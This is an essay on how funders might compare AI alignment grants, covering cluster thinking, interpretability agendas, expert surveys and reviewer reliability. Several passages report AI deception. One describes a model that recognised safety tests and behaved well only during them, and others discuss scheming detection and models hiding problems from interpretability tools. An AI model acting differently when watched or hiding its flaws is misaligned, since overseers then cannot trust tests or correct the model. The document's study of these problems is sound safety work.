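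A donor who uses cluster thinking considers the same facts but gives the space charity's win in the calculation only a little weight, because the calculation is so uncertain. The quality of the organisation, expert opinion and the record of similar charities all favour vaccination, and the donor is fairly confident about each. The donor chooses vaccination without deciding how likely space colonisation is or what it would be worth.

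Karnofsky calls this limit sandboxing. Under it, a very uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising. The limit depends on robustness, which is roughly the chance that a conclusion would survive more information, more perspectives and harder thought. A companion essay, *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (Karnofsky, 2014), compares two bets. One pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and the other pays $100 if a little-known business goes public. Someone might give each a 50 per cent chance, but if most of their past investments have failed, they have reason to distrust only their estimate for the business.

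Cluster thinking often comes with regression to normality, the rule that an argument with stranger implications must be more robust before anyone acts on it. A donor can apply the rule by adding "conventional wisdom is correct" to the list of perspectives, though Karnofsky says that cluster thinkers don't have to include it. They also don't have to call an uncertain outcome improbable, because the cap applies to an argument's influence, not its probability. A robust enough calculation settles the decision under either method.

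### Karnofsky's reasons for a cap

One badly estimated link can make a chain's overall probability badly wrong. Karnofsky cites the economist Robin Hanson, who listed ten propositions that together support signing up for cryonics and gave each a 50 to 80 per cent chance. At 65 per cent each, the chance that all ten hold would be 1.3 per cent. If one of them really had a chance of 1 in 100,000, that result would be 65,000 times too high. Karnofsky adds that correcting such mistakes usually makes unconventional actions look worse. This is less certain, because overlooking routes to success and being reluctant to give high probabilities can make a chain's result too low. A cap on the chain's influence limits the effect of both kinds of error, but it doesn't justify assuming that a long chain is too optimistic.

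He also asks what a drunk person should do about a clever argument for jumping from a height. They would use the same impaired judgement to decide how much to discount the argument, so a fixed limit on its influence is safer. A funder who has just met a charismatic applicant has a milder version of the problem. The limit helps only if the funder sets it before the meeting, since the applicant's charm could also affect the choice of limit.

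Another danger is that a huge speculative benefit can seem to justify a clear and immediate harm. Karnofsky thinks that some violent movements reasoned this way, and that a worse harm should require a more robust case. He accepts that people can overrate the robustness of an ideology, and that conventional beliefs can be terrible too. The argument matters little for Grants A and B, which harm nobody, but it would apply to a project that advanced AI capabilities now in the hope of making later systems safer.

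Karnofsky expects most of a donation's effects to be ones nobody listed. He finds that expert opinion often predicts "which way the arguments I haven't thought of yet will point". Similarly, an amateur stock trader should assume that a clever reason to disagree with the market is probably wrong. That is good advice when many informed people compete and soon learn whether they were right. But alignment research has few funders and slow feedback, so a project may lack money because nobody has assessed it properly.

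Karnofsky's last argument is that sequence thinkers settle on a best guess too early. The number that dominates their calculation, such as the value of colonising space, is often the hardest to investigate. Cluster thinking makes more decisions look close, which gives more reason to keep learning. Karnofsky expected this argument to persuade the fewest readers and said he had trouble finding convincing examples. A single model can also be used to estimate the value of further research, as titotal's simulation did for a charity evaluator. But many alignment chains fit Karnofsky's description, because nobody can yet test their most influential link.

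### Averaging predictions is not capping influence

The best-supported argument concerns forecasting. Karnofsky points out that successful forecasting systems in finance and politics combine several models and avoid letting one dominate. If one model's output differed from the others' by a factor of 10 billion, the system's designers would suspect a coding error.

*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) explains that combining forecasts helps because they often use different information and contain different errors. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that a simple average has repeatedly beaten more sophisticated weighting. The usual explanation is that forecasters make errors when estimating the best weights. So a funder with few records should be wary of fine distinctions in how it weights different perspectives.

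However, a commenter on titotal's first post about the optimizer's curse objected that this evidence concerns combining predictions, while cluster thinking combines verdicts about what to do. If a funder averages several models' predictions and then maximises expected value, one extreme model can still determine the choice. Suppose a funder expects 0.2 used results from Grant A, the year of research, and has ten equally credible models of Grant B, the training programme. Nine of the models predict 0.1 used results from B, which ranks A first, but the tenth predicts 100. The average for B is 10.09, about 50 times the figure for A, so the funder would choose B.

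The same problem arises when people are unsure which ethical theory is right. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, imagine a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One room contains one person, and the other has a 50 per cent chance of containing four. The robot gives 99 per cent credence to a theory that counts expected lives and 1 per cent to a theory with a nearly absolute duty to save someone in visible danger.

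| | Score under the 99 per cent theory | Score under the 1 per cent theory | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right-hand room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, following the theory it hardly believes. Szabo and colleagues propose ranking actions by their weighted median score, or by a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme scores before averaging. Under the median, the robot goes left. They prove that low-credence theories can never determine the choice in this way when actions are ranked by the median.

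Taking the median caps any one model's influence by a clear rule, but it discards information. In the example with ten models, the median for Grant B is 0.1 whether the tenth model predicts 1 used result or a million. If that model has a one in ten chance of being right, ignoring it gives up most of the expected value.

Whether an extreme model dominates also depends on how the funder combines the models. In the companion essay, Karnofsky treats the models as noisy measurements of one quantity and weights each by the inverse square of its uncertainty, much as Bayesian shrinkage does. A very uncertain model then has almost no influence, even on expected value. In a worked example, one model had a mean of about 156 billion, and combining it with two less uncertain models brought the mean down to 5,289. Karnofsky gave these means in the comments on the GiveWell post.

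Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, objected to this formula in the same comments. If one model predicts 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10 and another predicts 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100, the formula gives 1,089. Karnofsky found this reasonable because the first model is much more certain. Another commenter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, thought that when two confident models disagree this much, one of them must be badly wrong. A funder who can't tell which one is wrong would have to weight each prediction by its chance of being right, as Beckstead suggested. The larger prediction would then count heavily again. The formula therefore justifies a cap only when the models are noisy measurements of the same thing rather than rival accounts of how the world works.

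### What a cap can miss

Robert Wiblin, also commenting on the post, imagines a donor who believes that nothing exists beyond the solar system. The donor gives a space charity five out of five for potential impact but still prefers another charity. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10^22 times larger than the donor believed. The space charity already has the maximum score, so the donor's decision stays the same. Wiblin suspects that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but that it fails when the most is at stake.

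Karnofsky replied that leaving the decision unchanged could be rational, depending on what the donor originally doubted. If the donor doubted that the charity could affect space colonisation at all, discovering a larger universe should add little to the case for donating. If the donor thought the charity effective but the solar system too small to matter, the discovery should change the decision.

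Beckstead worried that several minor considerations, such as politeness or company policy, could outweigh an uncertain argument that an action would cause a nuclear meltdown. He also thought that a well-run, transparent opera charity might score too well against an average vaccination charity. Karnofsky answered that the cap on an argument's weight should rise with its certainty, so a very uncertain argument can matter only a little, a moderately certain one a lot, and a highly certain one overwhelmingly. This deals with the opera charity, because we can be confident that preventing children's deaths matters more. It helps less with the meltdown, because the danger itself is uncertain.

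Cluster thinking also provides no rule for where to cap one uncertain argument's influence. In 2023 GiveWell still defended cluster thinking, though its cost-effectiveness estimate remained its most important consideration. Staff also considered whether experts they trusted liked a programme, whether they themselves found its theory of change convincing, and whether its managers had a good record. GiveWell admitted that it had no settled way to apply these other considerations consistently. The decision-makers in finance and philanthropy it consulted all said they would never rely entirely on a quantitative model, which shows that looking beyond models is common but not that it leads to better decisions.

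Cluster thinking can also hide rationalisation. Helen Toner, another commenter, observed that someone who replaces every refuted argument with a new one may be weighing many perspectives or may just be defending a fixed conclusion. Beckstead worried about doing the latter himself, since a person with ten arguments can easily disregard the loss of one. Writing down the perspectives and their weights before knowing the answer would make rationalising harder.

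### Superforecasters and AI progress

Regression to normality has recently been a poor guide to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

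Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a Millennium Prize-type problem was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

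Some of Todd's errors came from forecasting a point halfway between the old trend in AI progress and the faster one that began in 2024, which Todd often did because nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. It did continue. Forecasting the midpoint resembles shrinkage with a factor of one half. *AI 2027*, an unusually aggressive scenario, was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it had predicted.

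The record is a serious problem for Karnofsky's forecasting argument, because he presented the same style of forecasting as an example to follow. But most forecasters held the conventional expectation that AI would not yet have large effects on output or employment, and they were right. The wrong forecasts about AI capabilities also share a cause, so they are weaker evidence against this style of forecasting than the same number of independent errors would be. And extending the recent trend would have been enough to do better, without a speculative causal chain.

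These results are a reason to limit how much conventional wisdom can influence the decision, as with any other uncertain perspective. For Grant B, assuming that trainees will have careers as long as those of researchers in other fields inflates the estimate if AI systems overtake them sooner, even though the assumption might seem cautious.

### Why keep the chains

Karnofsky favours cluster thinking for final decisions, but he believes the world needs more sequence thinking. A chain makes each assumption visible, so other people can challenge it. He thinks GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models have probably been more useful for making staff clarify and debate their views than for ranking charities.

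A chain can also lead to a good idea that convention would have ruled out. Karnofsky resisted the case for taking global catastrophic risks seriously because it looked like naive logic, but later found that people had researched it more thoroughly than he had thought. Chains also counter scope insensitivity, the tendency to respond similarly to problems of very different sizes. In Karnofsky's experience, sequence thinkers ask naive questions about unfamiliar subjects but eventually understand them more deeply.

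He therefore explores ideas with chains of reasoning but makes decisions with cluster thinking. He makes an exception for promising new ideas. He would support them even if they are probably flawed, as long as the support helps people test and improve them and doesn't displace better bets. An alignment funder could apply this by giving a strange agenda a small grant for an early test.

An exchange started by the commenter tlevin shows how easily people confuse sequence thinking with having too simple a model. At EA Global, an effective altruism conference, tlevin often heard people say that a particular policy or technical win wouldn't matter without some other, harder success. tlevin thought such a win could matter a great deal even if the harder effort failed, and saw the disagreement as one between cluster and sequence thinking.

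Another commenter replied that a sequence thinker can add the missing route to the model, just as a funder can count a testing tool that Grant A's researcher builds along the way. tlevin agreed that this is possible but thought sequence thinking tended to leave such routes out. The other commenter suspected that tlevin had little evidence for this. One model can include both routes, but looking from several angles may help a funder notice the second.

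### Five perspectives on Grants A and B

Suppose the funder scores, from 1 to 10, how strongly each of five perspectives favours one grant. The funder then caps each score at 1 if the perspective has low robustness, 3 if medium and 10 if high. All the findings below except the chain estimate are invented for illustration.

| Perspective | Finding | Favours | Score | Cap | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
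| Chain estimate | Training yields three times as many used results | B | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Past grants | Similar research grants did somewhat better | A | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Expert reviewers | Four out of six prefer the research | A | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Team | B's organisers have run two good programmes, while A's researcher is new | B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Learning | The funder can judge A's work after a year | A | 1 | 10 | 1 |

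Grant A wins by 4 points to 3. Without the caps, B would win by 5 to 4. If B's applicant claimed that B was 300 times as good as A instead of three times, the score for the chain estimate might rise to 10, but the cap would still limit it to 1 point, so the bigger claim wouldn't help. If the organisers traced their past trainees and confirmed the early links, the funder could raise the cap to 3 because the evidence was better, and B would win by 5 to 4.

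The cap also discards some information by treating a 300-fold lead the same as a threefold one. Suppose the two grants are equally good and each link is off by a factor of 3. Errors alone would then make B's estimate at least three times A's about 35 per cent of the time, but at least 300 times A's only about 2.5 per cent of the time. The larger lead is therefore much better evidence for B, unless the applicant has exaggerated.

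A's one-point win also depends on how the funder divides the perspectives. Counting academic reviewers separately from reviewers at AI companies could give A another point without any new evidence, just as splitting a link can change a chain estimate. If the reviewers based their opinions on the record of past grants, the funder has already counted that record twice in the table. A funder can reduce these problems by choosing the perspectives and caps before reading the applications, and by merging perspectives that rely on the same source.

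When the result is this close, the funder can learn more from the disagreements between perspectives than from the totals. Cotton-Barratt recommends going back to the assumptions when models give very different answers. Here, the chain estimate favours training while the record of past grants favours research, so the funder should compare the guesses in B's chain with what earlier trainees did. Carl Shulman, another commenter on Karnofsky's post, warns that enormous differences often appear because someone has counted a kind of benefit for one option but not the other. If B gets credit for trainees who later inspire other researchers, A should also get credit for researchers inspired by its results.

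## Comparing technical agendas by the length and testability of their chains

Two technical agendas can aim at the same result but differ greatly in how soon anyone will know whether they are working. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models, is a clear example. These models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. An automatic training process adjusts the weights, and developers mostly can't explain them.

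In December 2025, interpretability researchers disagreed publicly about how much they should try to explain. A team at Google DeepMind wants to solve specific problems in today's models, while Leo Gao of OpenAI wants to understand neural networks completely. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, is developing a mathematical method for predicting a model's behaviour from its weights.

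| Agenda | Link | Can anyone test it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Present-day tasks | A method stops a model from recognising safety tests | Yes |
| | The tests then expose bad behaviour they had missed | Yes |
| | The method works on far more capable models | Only as each model arrives |
| | Developers act on the findings | Only by watching what they do |
| Full understanding | Researchers accurately explain single behaviours of small models | Yes |
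| | They explain a whole small model | Yes, but nobody has done it |
| | The explanations extend to the largest models | Only in part |
| | The explanations show whether a model is scheming | Partly, on models with a planted goal |
| | Developers act on the findings | Only by watching what they do |
| ARC's theory | An algorithm predicts the average behaviour of random networks from their weights | Yes |
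| | It also works on trained networks | Yes, but it fails even on tiny ones |
| | It copes with real-world data | Only in simple cases |
| | It estimates how often a model would do something catastrophic | No, since nobody has defined "catastrophic" mathematically |
| | Developers train the model until that estimate is low enough | No |

### DeepMind's case for present-day tasks

When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to recognising a test. When they subtracted it, a technique called steering, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) emphasises that simple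 steering worked better here than more complex methods.

Neel Nanda's team at DeepMind uses this case to introduce *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and was disappointed with its own and others' progress. It now recommends that every project have a "North Star" and a "proxy task". The North Star is a goal that would clearly help people prepare for very advanced AI, and the proxy task is an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal.

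The team's best evidence is its own experience. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features in the hope that people can interpret each one. Researchers judged these tools partly by how accurately the features reproduced the original activity. The error fell, but nobody knew how small it had to be for the tools to be useful. The team learned much more from proxy tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders did help researchers discover things they weren't looking for, such as a model's hidden goal. The team decided that this didn't justify the field's level of investment and gave the work a lower priority.

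That failed prediction gave funders a measurement in place of a hopeful guess about one link in the chain. But success on a poor proxy task is weak evidence for the links that follow. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that explicitly write that they should lie. Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

### Gao's case for full understanding

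In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argues that a fix nobody understands could stop working without warning. He wants knowledge that will still apply to very advanced AI, which will probably differ from today's models. Understanding a model's internal workings could also distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour, such as whether the model is scheming or only appears to be.

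Gao agrees that research needs feedback, but thinks ambitious work already has it. Researchers can remove every part of a network outside their proposed explanation and check whether the behaviour remains. In 2022 an explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen components called attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the team trained new models designed to be easier to interpret.

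Every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao takes this to mean there is plenty of room for measurable progress. A funder should also ask whether a better score makes the later links in the chain more likely. The DeepMind team found sparse autoencoders disappointing on this point. Gao's removal test is more informative than the DeepMind team's error measure because it checks whether an explanation accounts for a behaviour, but it still doesn't show that anyone could explain a model thousands of times larger.

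One commenter on Gao's post thinks that full human understanding is unattainable, because a capable model contains more detail than any person can grasp. They want most of these agendas in the field's portfolio and suspect that the two sides disagree little about what to do. Another commenter argues that short-term methods are inherently limited, because a model trained until an interpretability tool stops finding problems may learn to hide them from the tool. A fuller explanation of the model might make problems harder to hide and would help developers correct the cause.

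### ARC's longer bet

Testing a model on examples can miss rare catastrophic behaviour, especially if the model behaves well whenever its input looks like a test. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate the probability of such behaviour without having to observe it. ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it never assumes that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

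The first link already works for some simple networks with random weights. If the inputs follow a known distribution, ARC's algorithm calculates statistics such as the mean and variance of the first layer's activity, uses them to calculate those of the second, and continues to the output. On average, this gives a better estimate than running the network on many random inputs with the same amount of computation. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its algorithms, so outsiders can check this link.

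Training gives a network structure that random weights lack. ARC hopes to record that structure as it forms and use it in the estimate, but its researchers don't fully understand any non-trivial example. According to the overview, continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag". Paul Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, says in a comment on *Returning to ARC* that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

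Later links have conceptual problems too. ARC needs a mathematical definition of good behaviour, which the overview calls the most neglected part of the agenda. A commenter on Christiano's post doubts that one is possible, because whether an action is aligned depends on what people meant and on the circumstances, neither of which is in the weights. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a different worry. The method has to explain scheming reliably, even though scheming doesn't affect the model's training performance, without wasting effort on countless other irrelevant details. A commenter who has since returned to ARC replies that most of the answers are much clearer in 2026, though not necessarily more comforting.

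Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but less than 50-50 that finding them is practical. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. If "very likely" means 90 per cent and "less than 50-50" means 40, there is a 36 per cent chance that both are true, and the remaining steps together must have about a 28 per cent chance of success to give 10 per cent overall. Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20 to 19.6 per cent. If that 0.4-point reduction came entirely from the 10 per cent chance of full success, full success would cut the risk by 4 percentage points.

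A funder has no reason to reduce the 10 per cent estimate for the chain's length alone, but might reduce it because it comes from ARC's director and has no track record behind it. The chain also has some alternative routes. ARC's earlier *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* separates subproblems that researchers must solve in full from those of which they need to solve only one.

Although the agenda depends on a long chain, Christiano thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a significant probability of finding out within six to 12 months. Suppose a similar agenda costs £1 million a year for five years and has a 10 per cent chance of success. If the first year exposes half of the failures, the funder can stop early in 45 per cent of cases. This cuts the expected cost from £5 million to £3.2 million without changing the chance of success. A long chain is therefore a better investment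 when its most doubtful step is tested first.

### What a preference for short chains leaves out

The strongest reason to fund some long-chain agendas is that the short-chain ones may all fail together. Christiano guesses that existing methods have a 20 to 30 per cent chance of breaking down before AI is broadly superhuman. Suppose the chance is 25 per cent, and that each short-chain agenda has an independent 50 per cent chance of success if existing methods hold up and no chance if they don't. The first short-chain agenda then adds 37.5 percentage points to the chance that at least one agenda succeeds, the fourth adds 4.7 and the fifth adds 2.3. A theoretical agenda with a 10 per cent chance of working where existing methods fail adds 2.5 points, so if all the agendas cost the same, the funder should fund it before the fifth short-chain one.

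If the theoretical agenda's true chance is 2 per cent, it adds only 0.5 points and should come after the seventh. Extra work on existing methods may also be worth more than this example implies. Christiano says developers are far from the limits of those methods, and a takeover could happen because they applied workable methods badly. He considers this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC's.

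Causal chains are also hard to estimate for basic research. In the comments on DeepMind's post, Richard argues that nobody could have written a theory of change for Newton's or Darwin's work in advance, and that planning around impact steers people away from such discoveries. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce more of the largest breakthroughs and says some of the field should do it. But the team expects too many researchers to choose it anyway, because they enjoy it. It suggests following curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, then looking for a task the findings help with.

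That check could filter out the wrong projects. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 reply, argues that requiring interpretability to always beat simpler methods on a metric will select for work that scores well, which may not be the work that produces understanding. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists findings that later proved useful elsewhere. For example, the discovery of "induction heads", components that help language models continue repeated patterns, enabled researchers to design better models of a different type. These findings support the case for basic research, but they pose a problem for a safety funder because most of the listed benefits made AI more capable.

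A sensible compromise is to ask that every agenda be testable early, even if its practical benefits would come much later. ARC's work on random networks won't help anyone deploy an AI system next year, but researchers can use it to check whether the theory is making progress.

### How experts rank the agendas

A funder could also ask experts which areas look most promising. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, did this for 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 rated at least one area in a field they knew.

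Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a five-point scale. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score of up to 25. They left out 29 areas that had too few ratings and ranked the other 76.

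| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 | 3 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and related abilities | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 | 4 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.5 | 7–8 |
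| 39 | Eliciting latent knowledge (getting models to report what they know) | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 | 8 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.9 | 6–7 |
| 75 | Theory of which solutions training algorithms favour | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.2 | 3 |
| 76 | Theory of how training searches for good weights | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.7 | 3 |

The results look better for DeepMind's approach than for Gao's. Applied interpretability ranks 13th, while feature and circuit analysis, which is closer to Gao's work, ranks 60th. But the second statement favours short chains by design, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, because it is about what $10 million can achieve in two years. They separately list some areas that experts thought important but hard to advance on that budget, including eliciting latent knowledge.

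Respondents also disagreed sharply about the importance of circuit analysis, which the average doesn't show. Their importance ratings had a variance of 2.95, the same as seven ratings of 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2 and 1 would have. Overall, they disagreed more about only one area, designing AI systems whose safety people can verify. They agreed most about detecting abilities that models hide or that nobody has measured, which ranked sixth with 16 raters.

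The first-place ranking of forecasting capabilities depends on very few people. At least one person rated the area's tractability but not its importance. If that person had rated its importance 3, its promise would have fallen from 21.3 to 19.1, putting it joint fourth. One respondent also worried that advances in AI capability could cancel out the area's safety benefits, which the score doesn't account for.

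The promise score measures agreement, not expected value. A rating of 4 means "agree" and doesn't imply twice the benefit of a 2. So although the top score is 4.6 times the bottom one, a pound spent on the top-scoring agenda doesn't necessarily do 4.6 times as much good.

### How much of a ranking is noise

Reviewers of research proposals often disagree, even within a single discipline. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed. Slides from NIH (2017) put the agreement between individual reviewers at 0.08, on a scale where 0.8 counts as reliable. Discussion raised agreement within panels to 0.67, but agreement between panels was slightly worse than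 chance, so one panel's consensus may not predict another's.

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) studied a much larger set of 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging the three to five reviews that a typical application received raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members.

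Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications and not from noise, which makes it the same quantity as the shrinkage factor k. If one review has reliability r, the average of n independent reviews has:

k = nr/(1 + (n − 1)r)

At the Norwegian foundation Dam, r was 0.18 and the average score was 4.71 out of 7. If an application scores 6 from a single reviewer, the best guess of what a very large panel would give it is 4.71 + 0.18 × 1.29 = 4.94. If 6 is the average of 14 reviews, k is 0.75 and the best guess is 5.68.

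The same correction changes the ranking of areas in the expert survey. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.25, which is within the Norwegian range, k is 0.5 for three raters, 0.75 for nine and 0.84 for 16. Each figure below is the product of an area's importance and tractability, after both have been moved towards the averages for all 76 areas (3.82 for importance and 3.53 for tractability).

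| Area | Raters | Published promise | Promise after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities | 3–4 | 21.3 | 17.4 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests | 3 | 20.2 | 16.7 |
| Tests for deception and scheming | 4 | 20.2 | 17.2 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 19.7 | 18.0 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 16 | 18.6 | 17.7 |

Monitoring AI agents moves from fourth to first, and detecting hidden abilities moves from sixth to second. The gap between the first and last areas in the table narrows from 2.7 points to 1.3. A funder would learn more by asking another ten people about these five areas than by debating their exact order.

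Reliability also depends on how much the proposals differ, because similar ones are harder to tell apart. If the variance between applications fell to a quarter and the noise stayed the same, a reliability of 0.25 would drop to 0.08. All the applications that Pier and colleagues used had won funding, either immediately or after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* cites analyses that covered the full range of applications and found reliabilities of at least 0.6 for several reviewers combined. So reviewers may be good at rejecting weak proposals and still have little basis for choosing within a shortlist, such as the 101 applications from which UK AISI's Alignment Project chose 60.

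Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. If they all undervalue long chains, adding more reviewers will make the ranking more reliable but no more accurate. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants in which a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations and 14 per cent fewer follow-up patents. A reanalysis found that nearly all the predictive power came from the top 2 per cent of scores. Among grants in the top 20 per cent, the more successful of two grants had the better score only 54 per cent of the time, and most funding decisions near the cut-off fall in that range.

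## The argument that training others multiplies impact

Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving set out the multiplier argument in March 2026. Someone who works on AI safety and has a month to spare could spend it on research or on persuading an equally talented friend to make a career in the field. The friend would add decades of work, almost doubling the person's lifetime impact. Bergal calls this the naive case for capacity building, because it depends on how good the direct work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people of similar ability.

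Bergal applied similar reasoning to her own career. She joined the funder in 2021 and at first split her time between technical grants and capacity building. She later moved to capacity building full-time, partly because she thought that team had several times as much impact, perhaps ten times. By 2026 she thought the technical opportunities had improved significantly, but she still considered capacity building massively underrated.

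If recruiting takes little time, it doesn't have to go well to be worthwhile. Someone who spends one of their 40 working years recruiting can add up to 40 years of someone else's work. The year is well spent if the recruit adds more than one year of equally good work, which is 2.5 per cent of a full career. A person who recruits full-time, or a funder who pays £200,000 for a training programme, has much less room for error. For them it matters how good the recruits are, whether they would have come anyway, whether several programmes claim the same career, whether some recruits speed up dangerous AI, and whether they arrive in time.

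### How good the recruits are

MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors, made about 120 offers from about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 cohort. Each cohort needs about 100 mentors, and mentoring takes time away from their own research. In a 2024 survey, 72 per cent of MATS alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value. The mentors who helped least were generally inexperienced or very short of time, so doubling a programme's budget might not double the number of good researchers it produces.

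Some people worry that fast recruitment lowers the quality of the field, as an influential memo argued in 2022. *AI safety undervalues founders* responds that the leading AI companies have since doubled or tripled in size each year, apparently without worrying about dilution. This is only partly reassuring, because a company usually notices when new staff do poor work, since its products suffer. Feedback in alignment research is slower, so weak work can attract money and attention for longer.

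In a discussion with Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, a commenter objected to counting researchers at all. Some research has to happen in sequence because each step depends on the one before. Anyone who adds up research hours without allowing for this will always conclude that the field needs more people. If a theory needs five years of successive insights, a few exceptional researchers may finish it sooner than a hundred average ones. Experiments that separate teams can run in parallel benefit more from having more researchers.

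Bergal asked Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, whether many recent hires at research and policy organisations could found a capacity-building organisation or help set its strategy early on. Shlegeris didn't know how many could. He said MATS and Redwood represented two philosophies for producing more technical safety research, and he thought it very unclear which was better. But he said that a rule against working on MATS in its early days would have turned out badly wrong.

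The argument works even if recruits are less productive than the recruiter. If the typical recruit does a fifth as much useful work, a month of successful persuasion still produces the equivalent of eight years of the recruiter's work.

### Who would have come anyway

Bergal's main evidence is a survey that her team ran in 2023, after a similar one in 2020. The 329 respondents were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed relatively likely to do so. They included staff at AI companies and safety organisations, and promising people early in their careers. The survey asked them to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their career path. Some answers were personal, such as "my partner", but 60 per cent of respondents listed at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. The most common were university groups (25 per cent), the careers advice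 organisation 80,000 Hours (20 per cent) and effective altruism conferences (12 per cent).

This is good evidence that many people in the field credit such programmes, but it can't show how often the programmes work, because people who attended one and then chose another career had little chance of being in the sample. Sixty per cent of 329 is about 197 people. That would be about one in ten participants if the programmes had reached 2,000 people and about one in a hundred if they had reached 20,000, but the survey results would be the same either way.

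The survey also can't show what respondents would have done otherwise. Students who already worry about AI are more likely to join an AI safety group, and they may name it as an influence even if they would have found another way in. The personal stories in Bergal's essay illustrate the difficulty. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, believed in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, but he didn't know anyone was working to make it go well. A conversation at a retreat led to a teaching job and then an internship. Julian Hazell, also at Coefficient Giving, says he would probably have found his way into AI governance eventually, but a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. For someone like Hazell, the programme adds only a head start, and a two-year head start would be 5 per cent of a 40-year career.

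Alumni surveys address this more directly. Of the 72 MATS alumni who responded in 2024, 78 per cent said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. "Possibly" could mean quite a low probability, and people who enjoyed a programme may overestimate its effect. Kidd thinks the right comparison is with junior researchers who apply for funding, move to a research hub and try to find a mentor by email. That seems reasonable, but it would be better to follow the careers of applicants who narrowly missed an offer. MATS would have plenty to choose from, since it turns away about 2,000 people per cohort.

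A recruit's previous work also has value. A commenter on Bergal's essay asked why someone with ten years' experience feeding the homeless should switch to AI safety. Another replied that two doctors with strong public health backgrounds were now doing exceptional work on AI risk. A funder who also cares about health should subtract what those doctors would have achieved in public health from the value of recruiting them.

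### Several programmes and one career

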